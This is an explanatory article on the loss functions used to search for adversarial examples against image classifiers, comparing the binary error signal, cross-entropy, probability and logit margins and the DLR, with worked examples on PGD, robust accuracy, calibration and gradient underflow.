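# Loss functions for adversarial test generation: confidence objectives and binary error signals

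## How a search for model failures works

Adversarial test generation tests machine-learning models by searching for inputs that they get wrong. An ordinary test counts a model's mistakes on a fixed set of examples, whereas an adversarial test takes an example the model gets right and looks for a slightly altered version that it gets wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the procedure that produces it an attack, even when the model's own developers run it.

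A search for model failures has to compare candidate inputs using a number called the objective. Machine-learning papers usually call it the "loss", and software testers call it the "fitness function". Some objectives are continuous, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The simplest is the binary error signal, or 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. It records what the tester wants to know, but it does not distinguish an input the model barely got right from one it got right easily.

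Testers search for changes that cause errors because small random changes seldom do. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared random changes with optimised ones on images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, caused no errors in a small network with two hidden layers. The perturbations found by optimisation averaged only 0.058 in size, but the same network misclassified every image that carried one.

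### From pixels to an answer

Most of the evidence on objectives comes from image classifiers, models that give a picture one label out of a fixed list. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the path from picture to label. The picture enters as a list of pixel values. From these the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that class i receives

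pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

where the z's are the logits and K is the number of classes. The results are all positive and add up to 1. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is always also the class with the highest logit, because softmax keeps the order.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier answers cat. Changing some pixels shifts the logits to 3.1, 2.9 and 1, which lowers the probability of cat to 52% but leaves the answer unchanged. Another small change shifts the logits to 2.9, 3.0 and 1. The probabilities are now 44%, 49% and 7%, and the answer is dog. The binary error signal changed only at the second step, although the true-class probability (the probability of the correct class) fell at both.

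### What counts as a failure

The test has to limit how far an input may move, because if someone repaints a cat until it is a dog, "dog" is the right answer. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written as ε. Carlini and Wagner list three common ways of measuring the distance. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common L∞ budget for small colour photographs is 8/255. Each pixel value has 256 possible levels, so this budget allows every value to rise or fall by up to eight levels at once.

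The original argument for such budgets was based on the precision of image formats. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reasoned in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a sensible classifier should not respond to changes below that size. That argument does not cover a budget of 8/255, which relies on the working assumption that no change within the budget alters the correct label. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) state this assumption openly in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. It lets the tester score thousands of altered images without asking a person to label any of them.

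For an image that the model correctly classifies as class c, a failure is any valid image within distance ε that the model assigns to a different class. This is the untargeted definition. A targeted search requires one particular wrong answer, such as "dog". Some searches drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The distance found then shows at which budgets the model fails. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds on this formulation.

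### The search loop and the three levels of access

Nearly all the methods follow the same loop. The search proposes a candidate input within the budget, runs the model on it, and computes the objective. The result determines whether the search keeps the candidate, discards it, or moves from it in some direction. The search stops when it finds a failure or has used all its allowed steps or model runs.

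How well the third step can work depends on what information the tester can get from the model. With full access to the network (a "white-box" setting), the tester can compute the gradient of the objective, which shows, for each pixel, which direction of small change would raise the objective and how steeply. Computing this takes one backward pass through the network, even for an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

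In a score-based search, the tester gets the model's output probabilities or logits but no gradients. The search can still compare two candidates and keep the one with the better objective value. Square Attack, which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) includes in its test suite, does this by random search. Uesato and colleagues instead use scores to estimate the gradient. They nudge the whole image in a random direction and in the opposite one, take the difference between the two objective values, and average many such differences to get the estimate.

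A label-only search, also called a decision-based or hard-label search, uses only the model's final answer for each input, such as "cat" or "dog". The binary error signal shows only whether that answer is wrong, so the search has to measure progress another way, for instance by the distance to the original image.

A tester who lacks access to the target model during the search can run the search on a different model, then test whether the resulting images also cause errors on the target. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Its success depends on how similar the two models are, so a failed transfer is hard to interpret.

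### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard search method when gradients are available. With an L∞ budget, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels.
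3. Move every pixel value by one small fixed step, up or down, whichever raises the objective.
4. Put any value that has left the budget back at the nearest allowed value, and do the same for any value below black or above white. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from a new random point.

In symbols, one update is x ← Proj(x + α · sign(g)), where g is the gradient, α the step size and Proj the return to the allowed region. (The name says "descent" although the search climbs. Climbing an objective and descending its negative are the same thing.)

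Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses typical settings of 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with three random starts, and keeps the worst result for each image. If the budget is eight brightness levels, each step is two levels, and a pixel that began at level 100 can range from 92 to 108. If a step takes it from 107 to 109, the projection sets it back to 108. Twenty steps is a light test, since strong runs may need a limit of thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

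The search starts from random points because the objective has many separate peaks within the budget, and each climb ends at a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of five images from two datasets. The peaks were far apart but had similar heights, with no extreme outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based search would find much higher ones. This is evidence about the height of their objective, cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the true-class probability), and doesn't establish that the model gives a wrong answer at the highest peak.

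### Guiding the search and judging the result

An objective can guide the search by indicating which way to move or which of two candidates to keep. It can also serve as the success test, which determines whether the search has found a failure. The binary error signal is the natural success test because it defines a failure. However, it cannot guide PGD through the region where the model is right, because it is 0 throughout that region and so has zero gradient, which gives PGD no direction to move in. A continuous objective that replaces the binary signal during the search is called a surrogate.

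*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) describes a generic algorithm that uses one loss to generate candidates and another to decide which to keep. At each step, the optimiser computes a new candidate using only the gradient of a surrogate loss. The algorithm then evaluates the candidate on the "loss of interest", for example the 0-1 loss. If the value is higher than that of the best candidate so far, the new candidate replaces it. The algorithm may even switch to a different surrogate at each restart.

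With the 0-1 loss as the loss of interest, the record can change only once, from 0 to 1, at the first wrong answer, so the run can stop there. Checking at every step also matters, because a search that checked only the final image would miss a wrong answer that appeared at step 12 and was gone by step 20.

Uesato and colleagues also use separate losses for the two tasks, searching with a margin between logits and reporting accuracy under the 0-1 loss. Carlini and Wagner try to use one function for both. They consider the condition that the model gives the target answer too non-linear for an optimiser to handle directly, so they look for continuous functions that are zero or below exactly when that condition holds. The optimiser can then follow the function's slope, and the function's sign shows whether the search has succeeded.

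A small experiment by Durgule suggests that the values of a surrogate can be a poor substitute for the success test. He trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and recorded the cross-entropy at every PGD step for 3,000 images per model. Models trained on adversarial examples had similar average loss curves even when their resistance to the attack differed substantially. The step at which the answer first became wrong separated the models more clearly. The experiment used one small network design on one easy dataset, so it is only an illustration.

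### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a given search finds no failure within the budget. Inputs that the model already gets wrong count as failures. Testers want to know the share for which no failure exists, but nobody can try every allowed perturbation, so the published figure always depends on the search used.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Anyone can confirm a failure that the search found by running the model on the image again, but a failure that the search missed counts as a success for the model. A weak search therefore makes a model look safer than it is, and Gowal and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security". A high score can result from a strong model or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues point out that we cannot tell which from the score alone.

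A defence's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which attack is used. Uesato and colleagues retested a prize-winning defence that cleans up images before classifying them. It had kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under a transfer attack with images made for the undefended model. When they ran PGD on the cleaner and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. A second defence, PixelDefend, also had 75% accuracy, on the ten-class photograph set CIFAR-10. It blocked gradient searches because the gradients vanished in its long clean-up procedure. The score-based search brought its accuracy below 10%, despite having less access to the model.

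Croce and Hein retested 49 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four searches that counts an image as a failure if any one of them succeeds. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The choice of objective alone can account for a large part of such a gap. For one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 89.48% under a version of PGD that used cross-entropy as its objective, but 0.00% when the same version used an objective built from logits and targeted each wrong class in turn.

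For other models, stronger searches have barely changed the measured accuracy under attack. Gowal and colleagues used far more computation and a better choice of surrogate losses to test a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry's group, and lowered its accuracy from 45.21% on the group's public leaderboard to 44.03%. RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, lists the same model at 44.04%. This close agreement between different strong searches is some reason to trust the number, though it is still an upper bound. As of April 2026, the top model on RobustBench had 73.71% accuracy under attack, while a model with ordinary training fell from 94.78% on unaltered images to 0.0%. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, and stronger searches have lowered a few entries below their AutoAttack score, one of them from 18.50% to 7.40%.

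Even an exact robust accuracy applies to only one budget, and Scionis and colleagues found that changing the budget changes nearly every model's rank. Robust accuracy is also an average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a score of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

### Why cross-entropy came first

The first searches reused the loss from training. A classifier learns by lowering its cross-entropy on the training images, so code for computing that loss and its gradient already exists. A tester only has to change the pixels instead of the network's weights, and raise the loss for the correct label instead of lowering it. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. They could not solve that problem exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's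 size and the classifier's continuous loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until the classifier output that label. They used the loss to guide the search and the label to check whether it had succeeded. Gowal and colleagues wrote this split into a general algorithm six years later.

Goodfellow and colleagues were more explicit about borrowing the training loss. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, as large as the perturbation budget allows, along the sign of the gradient of "the cost used to train the neural network". PGD essentially repeats this step at a smaller size, and Mądry and colleagues kept cross-entropy as the loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still gives cross-entropy as the typical choice. *TsallisPGD* (2026), which deals with models that label every pixel of an image, calls it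 a natural choice because it mirrors the training objective, then lists its faults as a loss for guiding attacks.

The convenience of a training loss is weak evidence that it is good at finding errors. In an early test, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and named cross-entropy, the one earlier papers had suggested most, the worst performer. That verdict looks harsh given their own results. Cross-entropy found a failure for every image, with perturbations roughly a quarter larger than those of the best objective, while three objectives built on softmax probabilities often found no failure.

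## What each objective measures

Six objectives are common in tests of image classifiers, and a tester can compute each one from the logits for one image and its correct label. In the formulas below, y is the correct class, w is the wrong class with the highest current logit, and z_y and z_w are their logits. Ignoring exact ties, the model makes an error when z_w is greater than z_y. The search tries to raise the objective.

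| Objective | Formula | Value that shows an error | Effect of multiplying all logits by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary error signal | 1 if z_w > z_y, otherwise 0 | 1 | None |
| One minus the true-class probability | 1 − p_y | No single cut-off with three or more classes | Value changes |
| Cross-entropy | −ln p_y | No single cut-off with three or more classes | Value changes |
| Probability margin | p_w − p_y | Any positive value | Value changes, sign does not |
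| Logit margin | z_w − z_y | Any positive value | Value grows by the same factor, sign does not change |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | (z_w − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | Any positive value | None |

One minus the true-class probability and cross-entropy both depend only on p_y. Both rise as p_y falls, so they rank inputs in the same order, but they rise by different amounts. A fall in p_y from 2% to 1% adds 0.01 to the first and 0.69 to cross-entropy. Neither formula contains w, so neither compares the correct class with the most probable wrong class.

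Both margins compare a wrong class w with the correct class y. The probability margin is the difference between their softmax probabilities, p_w − p_y, and the logit margin is the difference between their raw scores. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) builds an attack around the probability margin. The two margins always have the same sign, because softmax keeps the order of the classes. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels their shared denominator, so the logit margin equals ln(p_w / p_y) and depends only on the ratio of the probabilities. If w has 2% and y has 1%, the logit margin is 0.69, the same as if they had 60% and 30%. The probability margin is 0.01 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. A tester who receives only probabilities can use the same formula to compute the logit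 margin.

Xie and colleagues also relate the logit margin to cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is −z_y + ln S, where S is the sum of exp(zᵢ) over all K classes. The log-probability of the rival class w, ln p_w, is z_w − ln S. Adding the two cancels ln S and leaves the logit margin, z_w − z_y. Cross-entropy by itself keeps the ln S term, so it can rise when the logits of several unimportant classes increase slightly, even if w has come no closer to overtaking y.

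Croce and Hein designed the DLR to be unaffected by adding a constant to every logit or multiplying every logit by a positive constant, since neither changes the model's answers. It divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest logit, z₍₁₎, and the third highest, z₍₃₎, so it needs at least three classes. An added constant cancels in both differences, and a multiplier cancels in the ratio. For a correct answer the DLR lies between −1 and 0. For the cat picture with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, it is −2/3. It rises to −0.10 when the logits are 3.1, 2.9 and 1, and to +0.05 when they are 2.9, 3.0 and 1 and the answer has become dog.

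### Targeted forms

The formulas above are untargeted, because w is whichever wrong class is currently strongest. A targeted objective replaces w with one chosen class, t, which is useful when some mistakes are more harmful than others. *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pharmacy pills. Giving a patient glipizide, which lowers blood sugar, instead of the sleep medication trazodone is more dangerous than the reverse. For each pair of classes, the paper's method searches for the perturbation within the budget that maximises p_t, then uses the resulting images to train a more cautious classifier.

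The targeted form of cross-entropy is ln p_t, which the search tries to increase, and the targeted logit margin is usually z_t − z_y. If z_t − z_y is positive, the model is wrong because t outranks y, but its answer may not be t, since another class may outrank both. A tester who needs a margin that is positive only when the model predicts t has to subtract the highest logit among all other classes from z_t.

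The DLR needs a further change. If y has the highest logit and t the third highest, the numerator is z₍₃₎ − z₍₁₎ and the denominator is z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, so the ratio is −1 however close the two logits are. Croce and Hein avoid this by replacing z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth highest logits.

### What the true-class probability can establish

Because p_y does not show how strong the rival class is, only sufficiently high or low values determine whether the answer is right. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) gives two guarantees for a classifier with K classes, one for high values and one for low values.

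- If p_y is above 1/2, the answer is right. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can exceed p_y.
- If p_y is below 1/K, the answer is wrong. The K probabilities add up to 1 and so average 1/K, which means that at least one other class must be above that average.

When the true-class probability p_y is between 1/K and 1/2, the prediction may be right or wrong, depending on how the remaining probability, 1 − p_y, is divided among the K − 1 wrong classes. The most probable wrong class has a probability of at least (1 − p_y)/(K − 1), when all the wrong classes share equally, and at most 1 − p_y, when it takes everything. With ten classes and a true-class probability of 40%, that range is 6.7% to 60%. Subtracting p_y gives a probability margin between −0.33, which is clearly correct, and +0.20, which is clearly wrong.

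As cross-entropy values, the two thresholds are ln 2 and ln K, or 0.693 and 2.303 for ten classes. When the loss falls between them, the answer can be right or wrong. This range widens with the number of classes, and its upper end is 4.605 for 100 classes and 6.908 for the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet test.

Corbière and colleagues found that right and wrong answers overlapped very little in this range on CIFAR-10 test images. They suggest this may be because networks tend to be overconfident, and so seldom give the correct class a middling probability. Overlap is therefore less of a concern when grading ordinary test images than in an adversarial search, which usually starts from a confident right answer and lowers p_y step by step, moving its candidates into the undecided range.

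With only two classes, 1/K equals 1/2, so the undecided range between them disappears. The wrong class has probability 1 − p_y, so the probability margin is 1 − 2p_y and the logit margin is ln((1 − p_y)/p_y). Both margins cross zero at p_y = 1/2, where cross-entropy is 0.693. The DLR is undefined for two classes, but the other four continuous objectives rank every pair of inputs identically and place the start of the error at the same point.

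### Two altered versions of one image

With ten classes, the objectives can disagree about which of two inputs is closer to an error. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives all ten logits for two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both made with a budget of 8/255. These logits are enough to compute every objective. The correct class is 4, and its strongest rival in both versions is class 6. At point A, the model gives class 4 a probability of 30.25% and class 6 a probability of 20.24%, so it classifies the image correctly. At point B, the probabilities are 34.74% and 57.45%, so it misclassifies the image.

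| Objective | Point A (right answer) | Point B (wrong answer) | Higher at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary error signal | 0 | 1 | B |
| One minus the true-class probability | 0.698 | 0.653 | A |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 | A |
| Probability margin | −0.100 | 0.227 | B |
| Logit margin | −0.402 | 0.503 | B |
| DLR | −0.358 | 0.135 | B |

Cross-entropy ranks the two points in the wrong order. A search that kept the candidate with the higher cross-entropy would keep A, which the model gets right, and discard B, the failure it was looking for. Checking the model's answer at every step, as in the algorithm by Gowal and colleagues, would keep the search from losing B, but the search would still be following a misleading objective.

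The reversal comes from the eight classes other than 4 and 6, which share 49.5% of the probability at A but only 7.8% at B. The perturbation at A scattered probability from the correct class across the others, so none of them gained enough to overtake it. At B the correct class kept slightly more probability, but nearly all the rest went to class 6. Cross-entropy is the same whether the remaining probability is scattered or concentrated, while the margins depend on how concentrated it is. A single pair shows that this reversal can happen, but not how common it is.

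### Near-misses

A near-miss is an input that the model classifies correctly, but only narrowly. This can mean that a small change to the pixels would change the answer, or that the model's scores for the correct class y and a wrong class w are close. The size of the smallest pixel change that would change the answer determines whether a failure exists within the perturbation budget, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. A search therefore relies on the scores, which each objective uses differently.

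Three inputs to a ten-class model can have the same true-class probability, say 49%, but different rival probabilities. In the first, the other nine classes have about 5.7% each. In the second, one rival has 48%, and in the third, one rival has 51%. The model easily gets the first right, only just gets the second right and gets the third wrong, but cross-entropy is 0.713 for all three. The binary error signal separates only the third from the others. The logit margins are −2.16, −0.02 and +0.04, which separate all three.

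The probability margin separates them too, but a value close to zero does not always mean a close contest. In a model with 1,000 classes, the correct class might have 2% and the strongest rival 1%. The probability margin is then −0.01, the same as for 49% against 48%, even though the correct class has twice its rival's probability. The logit margin is −0.69 in the first case and −0.02 in the second.

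The DLR measures the gap between the top two logits relative to the gap between the first and third. Logits of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8, with the correct class first, give a logit margin of −0.1 and a DLR of −0.5. Logits of 3.0, 2.0 and −7.0 give a logit margin of −1.0 and a DLR of −0.1. The logit margin therefore ranks the first input as closer to misclassification, while the DLR ranks the second as closer. As Croce and Hein intended, the denominator steers the search towards points where one other class's logit matches that of the correct class and the rest are well below.

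The geometry of a classifier's last layer gives a reason to expect the logit margin to reflect distance to the decision boundary. This layer typically computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features. In that feature space, the boundary between two classes is flat, and an input's distance to it is the difference between the two logits divided by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. If that divisor is the same for every pair of classes, the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary. But this distance is measured between features, and the earlier layers may stretch or compress distances between pixels by different amounts for different images.

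In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured how well the logit margin tracks the pixel distance in 32 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models trained to resist attacks. They estimated each test image's pixel distance with an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, then compared how the two measures ranked the images. For 30 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.68 and 0.85, which means that, ignoring ties, the measures agreed on which of two images was closer to the boundary for about 84% to 93% of pairs. For the other two models, the correlation was 0.28 and 0.43.

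The difference matters when a tester uses the margin to flag vulnerable images. Ngnawé and colleagues set the cut-off to catch 95% of the images whose answer could change within a budget of 8/255. That cut-off wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of the remaining images for the 30 models with high correlations, and about 83% for the two exceptions. The logit margin is a good measure of near-misses on most of these models, but a tester cannot assume that it works on a new one. The study also supports using the margin to guide a search only indirectly, because it compared different unaltered images, whereas a search compares altered versions of the same image.

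### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant keeps their order, so it changes neither the model's answers nor its true robust accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this is the only linear rescaling that never changes an answer. It does change the probabilities, since a larger constant moves probability towards the top class and a constant close to zero makes all classes nearly equally likely.

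The change can reverse how cross-entropy ranks two points. If every logit at points A and B doubles, the true-class probability rises from 30.25% to 54.0% at A and falls from 34.74% to 26.7% at B. Cross-entropy becomes 0.616 at A and 1.320 at B, so B, the failure, now ranks higher. A cross-entropy search can therefore move in different directions on two models that classify every possible image identically. The logit margins double to −0.804 at A and 1.006 at B, the probability margins become −0.298 and 0.464, and the DLR values stay at −0.358 and 0.135.

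Multiplying the logits by a large enough constant would make cross-entropy separate any right answer from any wrong one, since the loss would approach zero for right answers and grow without limit for wrong ones. However, this would not help a gradient search, because very large logits also make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish at confident right answers.

The scale of the logits also affects comparisons between models. A logit margin of −4 in one model may correspond to −2 in another that gives identical answers, so the margin alone does not show which model came closer to an error. Within a single model, multiplying all logits by the same positive constant never changes which of two inputs has the higher logit margin. Only the binary error signal and the DLR keep the same values under this rescaling.

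### Confidence and the chance of being right

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. Softmax does not guarantee this, so a softmax probability of 80% may not mean an 80% chance that the answer is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be right if the model is calibrated. "Confidence" here means the probability of the class the model chose, which equals the true-class probability only when the answer is right.

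The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A bin with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 75% has a difference of 0.15. Because the differences are absolute, the result does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error for two-class models into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the whole.

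Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident, and identified the training loss as a possible cause. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy on those images got worse, because the network's probabilities became less accurate. Error rate and cross-entropy can therefore move in opposite directions even without an attack.

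A common correction is temperature scaling, which multiplies all logits by one constant chosen to give the lowest cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled images. This rescaling, which *The Well-Tempered Classifier* analyses, changes confidence without changing accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results with and without temperature scaling because differences in scale can hide trends between models.

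Newer networks can instead be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet for three more recent image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. Temperature scaling did not always help on altered images. On heavily corrupted images, it increased EVA's calibration error, by 0.034 at the highest severity. A probability that is accurate on ordinary photographs may therefore be inaccurate on the images a test generates.

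Calibration also describes groups of predictions, and a search deliberately picks unusual members of the group. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) ran a score-based search that lowered a model's confidence but rejected any change that altered its answer. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of a ResNet-50 network fell from 91.6% to 46.5%, while its accuracy stayed at 88.1%. Its calibration error rose from 0.052 to 0.540. A tester who looked only at confidence would see a large effect, but the binary error signal would register no new failures. Because the search was designed not to cross the decision boundary, the result does not show that these images would resist an attack that could cross it.

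## How much gradient each objective provides

PGD computes each step from the gradient of the objective, not from its value. An objective that is flat around the current image therefore cannot guide the search, even if it ranks images well.

Every objective here depends on the pixels only through the logits. The chain rule therefore splits its gradient into two parts:

∇L = Σᵢ (∂L/∂zᵢ) · ∇zᵢ

The factor ∇zᵢ shows how each pixel affects the logit of class i. It comes from the network and is the same for all objectives. The factor ∂L/∂zᵢ is the weight of class i in the objective L, so we can compare objectives by comparing these weights.

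### Why the binary error signal has no slope

The binary error signal has zero gradient even when the model barely classifies an image correctly. Logits change continuously with the pixels, so even if the correct class leads by only 0.001, it keeps its lead under small enough pixel changes. The signal therefore stays at 0 in a small region around the image. It likewise stays at 1 in a small region around an image that the model misclassifies.

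The binary error signal jumps only at the decision boundary, where two logits tie and the signal has no derivative. This boundary normally has zero volume in image space, so a search almost never lands on it.

### The weights of the continuous objectives

Under softmax, raising a class's own logit zᵢ raises its probability pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and raising another logit zⱼ lowers pᵢ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Negating these derivatives for the true class gives the weights for one minus the true-class probability. Cross-entropy is −z_y + ln S, where S is the sum of the exponentials, and the derivative of ln S with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ)/S, which is pᵢ. The weights for the probability margin are the derivatives of p_w minus those of p_y. The logit margin is a difference between two logits, so its weights are constants.

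| Objective | Weight on the true logit z_y | Weight on the strongest rival z_w | Weight on any other zᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary error signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One minus the true-class probability | −p_y(1 − p_y) | p_y p_w | p_y pᵢ |
| Cross-entropy | −(1 − p_y) | p_w | pᵢ |
| Probability margin | −p_y(1 − p_y + p_w) | p_w(1 + p_y − p_w) | pᵢ(p_y − p_w) |
| Logit margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The weights in each row add up to zero, because adding a constant to every logit changes none of these objectives. The weights for one minus the true-class probability are the cross-entropy weights multiplied by p_y, so the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length.

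The weights of the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) shrink in inverse proportion to the scale of the logits. While the answer is right, the weight on the rival is 1/(z_y − z₍₃₎), so multiplying all the logits by 100 makes it 100 times smaller. The softmax-based weights, by contrast, can shrink exponentially.

### A confident right answer

Suppose a three-class model gives logits of 10, 0 and 0, with the correct class first. Softmax gives that class a probability of 99.991% and each of the others 0.0045%. The table shows the weight on the true logit at this point, at a tie between two classes, and at a confident wrong answer.

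| Objective | Logits (10, 0, 0) | Logits (5, 5, 0) | Logits (0, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary error signal | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| One minus the true-class probability | −0.00009 | −0.25 | −0.00005 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.00009 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Probability margin | −0.00014 | −0.50 | −0.00009 |
| Logit margin | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For the confident right answer, the cross-entropy weight is about 11,000 times smaller than the logit-margin weight because softmax has saturated. The true class already has nearly all the probability, so a small change in its logit barely changes any probability.

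A small gradient does not necessarily slow PGD down. With an L∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a gradient of −0.00009 produces the same step as −1. In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy and one minus the true-class probability would produce identical steps. The gradient's size matters when the search balances it against another quantity, such as the size of the perturbation, or when the gradient is too small for the computer to store accurately.

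The relative sizes of the weights determine the direction of each step. For the cat picture with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, cross-entropy gives 73% of its upward push to dog and 27% to fox. The probability margin gives 87% to dog and 13% to fox, and the logit margin gives all of it to dog.

This can reverse the direction of a step. For example, brightening a pixel by one unit might raise the dog logit by 0.1, lower the fox logit by 0.4 and leave the cat logit unchanged. Cross-entropy has a slope of −0.005 for this pixel, so its step darkens the pixel. The logit margin has a slope of +0.1 and the probability margin has a slope of +0.007, so their steps brighten it.

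### After the answer has changed

Once the model is wrong, cross-entropy provides a larger gradient than the true-class probability. At logits of (0, 10, 0), where the true class has a logit of 0, cross-entropy still rises by about one unit for every unit the true logit falls. The true-class probability is already down to 0.0045%, so lowering the logit further barely changes it.

That extra push is wasted if the search stops at the first wrong answer, but it can help when the failure has to survive some disturbance. Croce and Hein tested six defences that add randomness to the model, so an image just past the boundary may be classified correctly on the next run. In all nine tests, cross-entropy left a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted DLR, in one case 7.19% against 12.63%. They note that maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, which helps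 when a bare misclassification isn't enough. On deterministic models, the DLR had the lower average robust accuracy.

The targeted form, ln p_t, reverses the pattern. Its weight on the target's logit is 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 when the target is improbable and close to 0 when the target's probability is high. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) proves that the gradient of targeted cross-entropy approaches zero as the target's probability approaches 1. Taking the gradient's sign does not help once rounding has made the gradient exactly zero.

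An objective built on logits has no such limit. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses such an objective, with a setting for how far the target's logit must exceed the others before widening the gap stops improving the objective. A tester who wants confident failures, perhaps to try on a second model, can raise that setting.

### When the computer rounds the gradient to zero

In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy gradient keeps shrinking, but its weights never reach zero. On a computer, the smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format (single precision) is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller becomes 0. This is called underflow.

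Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), calculated when rounding makes the cross-entropy gradient zero. If the true class has the highest logit and leads the second by Δ, the runner-up's probability is at most exp(−Δ). Single precision rounds this to 0 once Δ reaches about 103.28. The true-class probability is then exactly 1, and every cross-entropy weight is exactly 0. The limit is about 16.64 in half precision and 744.44 in double precision. Beyond it, the sign of the gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the image at its starting point.

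A training method can produce leads this large. Defensive distillation, an early defence, divided a network's logits by a constant, such as 100, during training but not in use, so the network learned to produce logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute logits summed to an average of 482 in a distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one. For most images, the distilled network's softmax gradient rounded to 0.

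Defensive distillation had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the logits succeeded on every image. For handwritten digits, the average L2 perturbation was 2.2, compared with 1.76 on the undistilled network, so distillation had added little protection. Dividing the logits by 100, as during training, also made the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues work again. It did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

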